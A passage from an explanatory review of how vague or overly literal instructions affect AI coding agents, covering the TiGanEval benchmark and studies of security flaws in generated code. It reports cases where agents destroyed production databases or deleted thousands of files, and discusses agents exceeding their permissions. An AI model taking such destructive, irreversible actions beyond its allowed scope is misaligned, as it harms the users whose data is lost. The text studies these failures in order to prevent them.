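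The other safeguards don't depend on anyone foreseeing the mistake. If the token had worked only for domains, the deletion would have failed, whatever the agent had understood. Backups stored elsewhere would have limited the loss. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also points out that the agent had production-level access for a routine task. So the vague limit explains at most why the agent attempted the deletion, and the damage was so great because of the permissions and the way backups were stored.

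*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar case that followed in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. This time backups restored only part of the data. Antipov, too, draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions.

Clearer wording wouldn't prevent every accident, because some have technical causes. In a case reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent deleted the files because it mishandled junctions, which are links from one folder to another. We also can't use news reports to estimate how often vague instructions lead to disaster, because they rarely cover cases where nothing went wrong.

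### When the literal instruction is wrong

An agent that does exactly what the user says and nothing else will fail when the user has misunderstood the problem. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply got lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

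Liu and colleagues use "outcome alignment" to mean the ability to avoid this by working out what the result must satisfy from the instruction and the project together. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can find the rest in the code or records, or by running experiments. Asking questions is of limited use because the user doesn't know the missing requirements either, unlike in the experiments where a simulated user held all the answers.

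If a submission fails, the simulated user sees a consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction. The agent can submit up to four times. In the literal condition, the agent is prompted to treat the instruction as complete. In the investigating condition, it treats the instruction as evidence and looks for further requirements. A third condition supplies the full requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

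| Model | Literal, first submission | Investigating, first submission | Investigating, by fourth submission | Full requirements, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
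| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

On the first submission, agents that investigated scored 53 to 67 points lower than agents with the full requirements. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this loss, which was 23 to 43 points when measured by the share of individual requirements met. Investigating raised that share by 16 to 34 points compared with following the instructions literally.

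The agents often failed despite having the evidence they needed. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by weaker models, and found that the agent had mishandled evidence in 72. In 21 of these, it ran a check that showed the violation but didn't fix it. In another 25, it made up a rule that differed from the one the project documented. Making the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models tested this way.

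Everyday requests are usually more complete than the instructions in TiGanEval, which all omit at least three of five requirements. Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements in these sessions from the project, which suggests that the ability to infer missing requirements would be useful.

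TiGanEval rewards agents for going beyond the instruction, while UnderSpecBench penalises them for it. The two are compatible if we separate what an agent infers about the result from what it infers about its permissions. The payment logs are good evidence that a customer should pay once, but a phrase that fits four branches doesn't show which one the user wants deleted. An agent could reasonably act on the first kind of inference and ask before acting on the second. Neither benchmark tests whether training a model to infer more would also make it exceed its permissions more often.

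### Security flaws from imprecise prompts

Generated code can also do harm long after the agent has finished. A login page that stores passwords in plain text works just as well in a demonstration as a secure one, so ordinary tests can easily miss security flaws.

There is limited evidence on whether vaguer descriptions lead to more such flaws. The main controlled study, *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), uses 165 Python tasks written around 33 known types of weakness. Each task has four descriptions of similar length, written as if by an expert, an intermediate developer, a junior programmer and a novice. The expert's description is complete and precise, while the novice's lacks many details and contains contradictions. None mentions security or specifies how to write the code. Ten models wrote the programs, and the table shows the percentage of working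 programs with a flaw.

| Type of weakness | Expert | Intermediate | Junior | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Handling of unusual conditions | 23.1 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 58.6 |
| Control flow | 14.8 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 36.4 |
| Management of resources | 18.4 | 27.9 | 24.4 | 34.6 |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.3 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 18.1 |
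| Calculations | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Unsafe handling of input, such as injection | 31.3 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

The unweighted average rate over the eight groups rises from 18.6% for experts to 23.0% for junior programmers and 33.8% for novices. Most of the increase comes between junior programmers and novices, where the descriptions also start to contradict themselves, so it's hard to tell how much is due to vagueness. Two groups didn't get worse, although the abstract describes the increase as consistent. Rewording the descriptions without changing their content moved the rates by about five percentage points at most, in no consistent direction. That fits the small average effect of surface noise on correctness.

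The study's judgments are weaker evidence than a failed test, because an automated review compared each program with a checklist for its weakness and nobody had to show that an attack would work. The rates also exclude programs that didn't do what the task required. These were more common with poor descriptions, so each column covers a somewhat different set of tasks. The upward trend still appeared when three language models voted on the flaws.

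A more detailed prompt isn't always safer, though. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) took 70 real flaws from applications built almost entirely through AI agents. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature in different ways, and checked whether the flaw came back. It returned in 25.7% of runs with a short, non-expert prompt and in 45.7% with a detailed one full of technical instructions. Asking for production-ready code lowered the rate to 11.0%.

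Wang and colleagues' expert descriptions specified the behaviour and left the method to the model, whereas the detailed prompts in the second experiment prescribed methods, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Deng and colleagues saw agents follow the detailed prompts more literally, which left the agents less room for their own security judgment. In one real project, the instruction file specified a Caesar cipher, which merely shifts each character along the alphabet, to protect a secret key, and the agent used it. A precise instruction from someone who doesn't know the risks can therefore be worse than a vague one.

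In a more direct test, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) used Claude Code and Codex to build two versions of each of 100 web applications, one from a prompt that stated security requirements and one from a prompt that left them out. Automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems when the prompt included a paragraph of requirements, such as hashing passwords and validating input (ratio 0.65, confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71). Those versions also declared roughly twice as many outside packages and drew a larger number of serious warnings about known flaws in those packages. Scanner reports include false alarms, so the reduction in real vulnerabilities could be larger or smaller.

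Results for older models are mixed. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) found that security guidance made serious weaknesses in GPT-4o's code rarer but minor ones more common.

A general reminder to write secure code is less effective than a list of security requirements. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the share of tasks with correct and secure solutions by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of four recent models, but most tasks remained insecure. The models still did very badly on tasks about exposing private information or contacting unsafe addresses. A request to "be secure" doesn't specify which data the program must withhold, and often only the user knows that.
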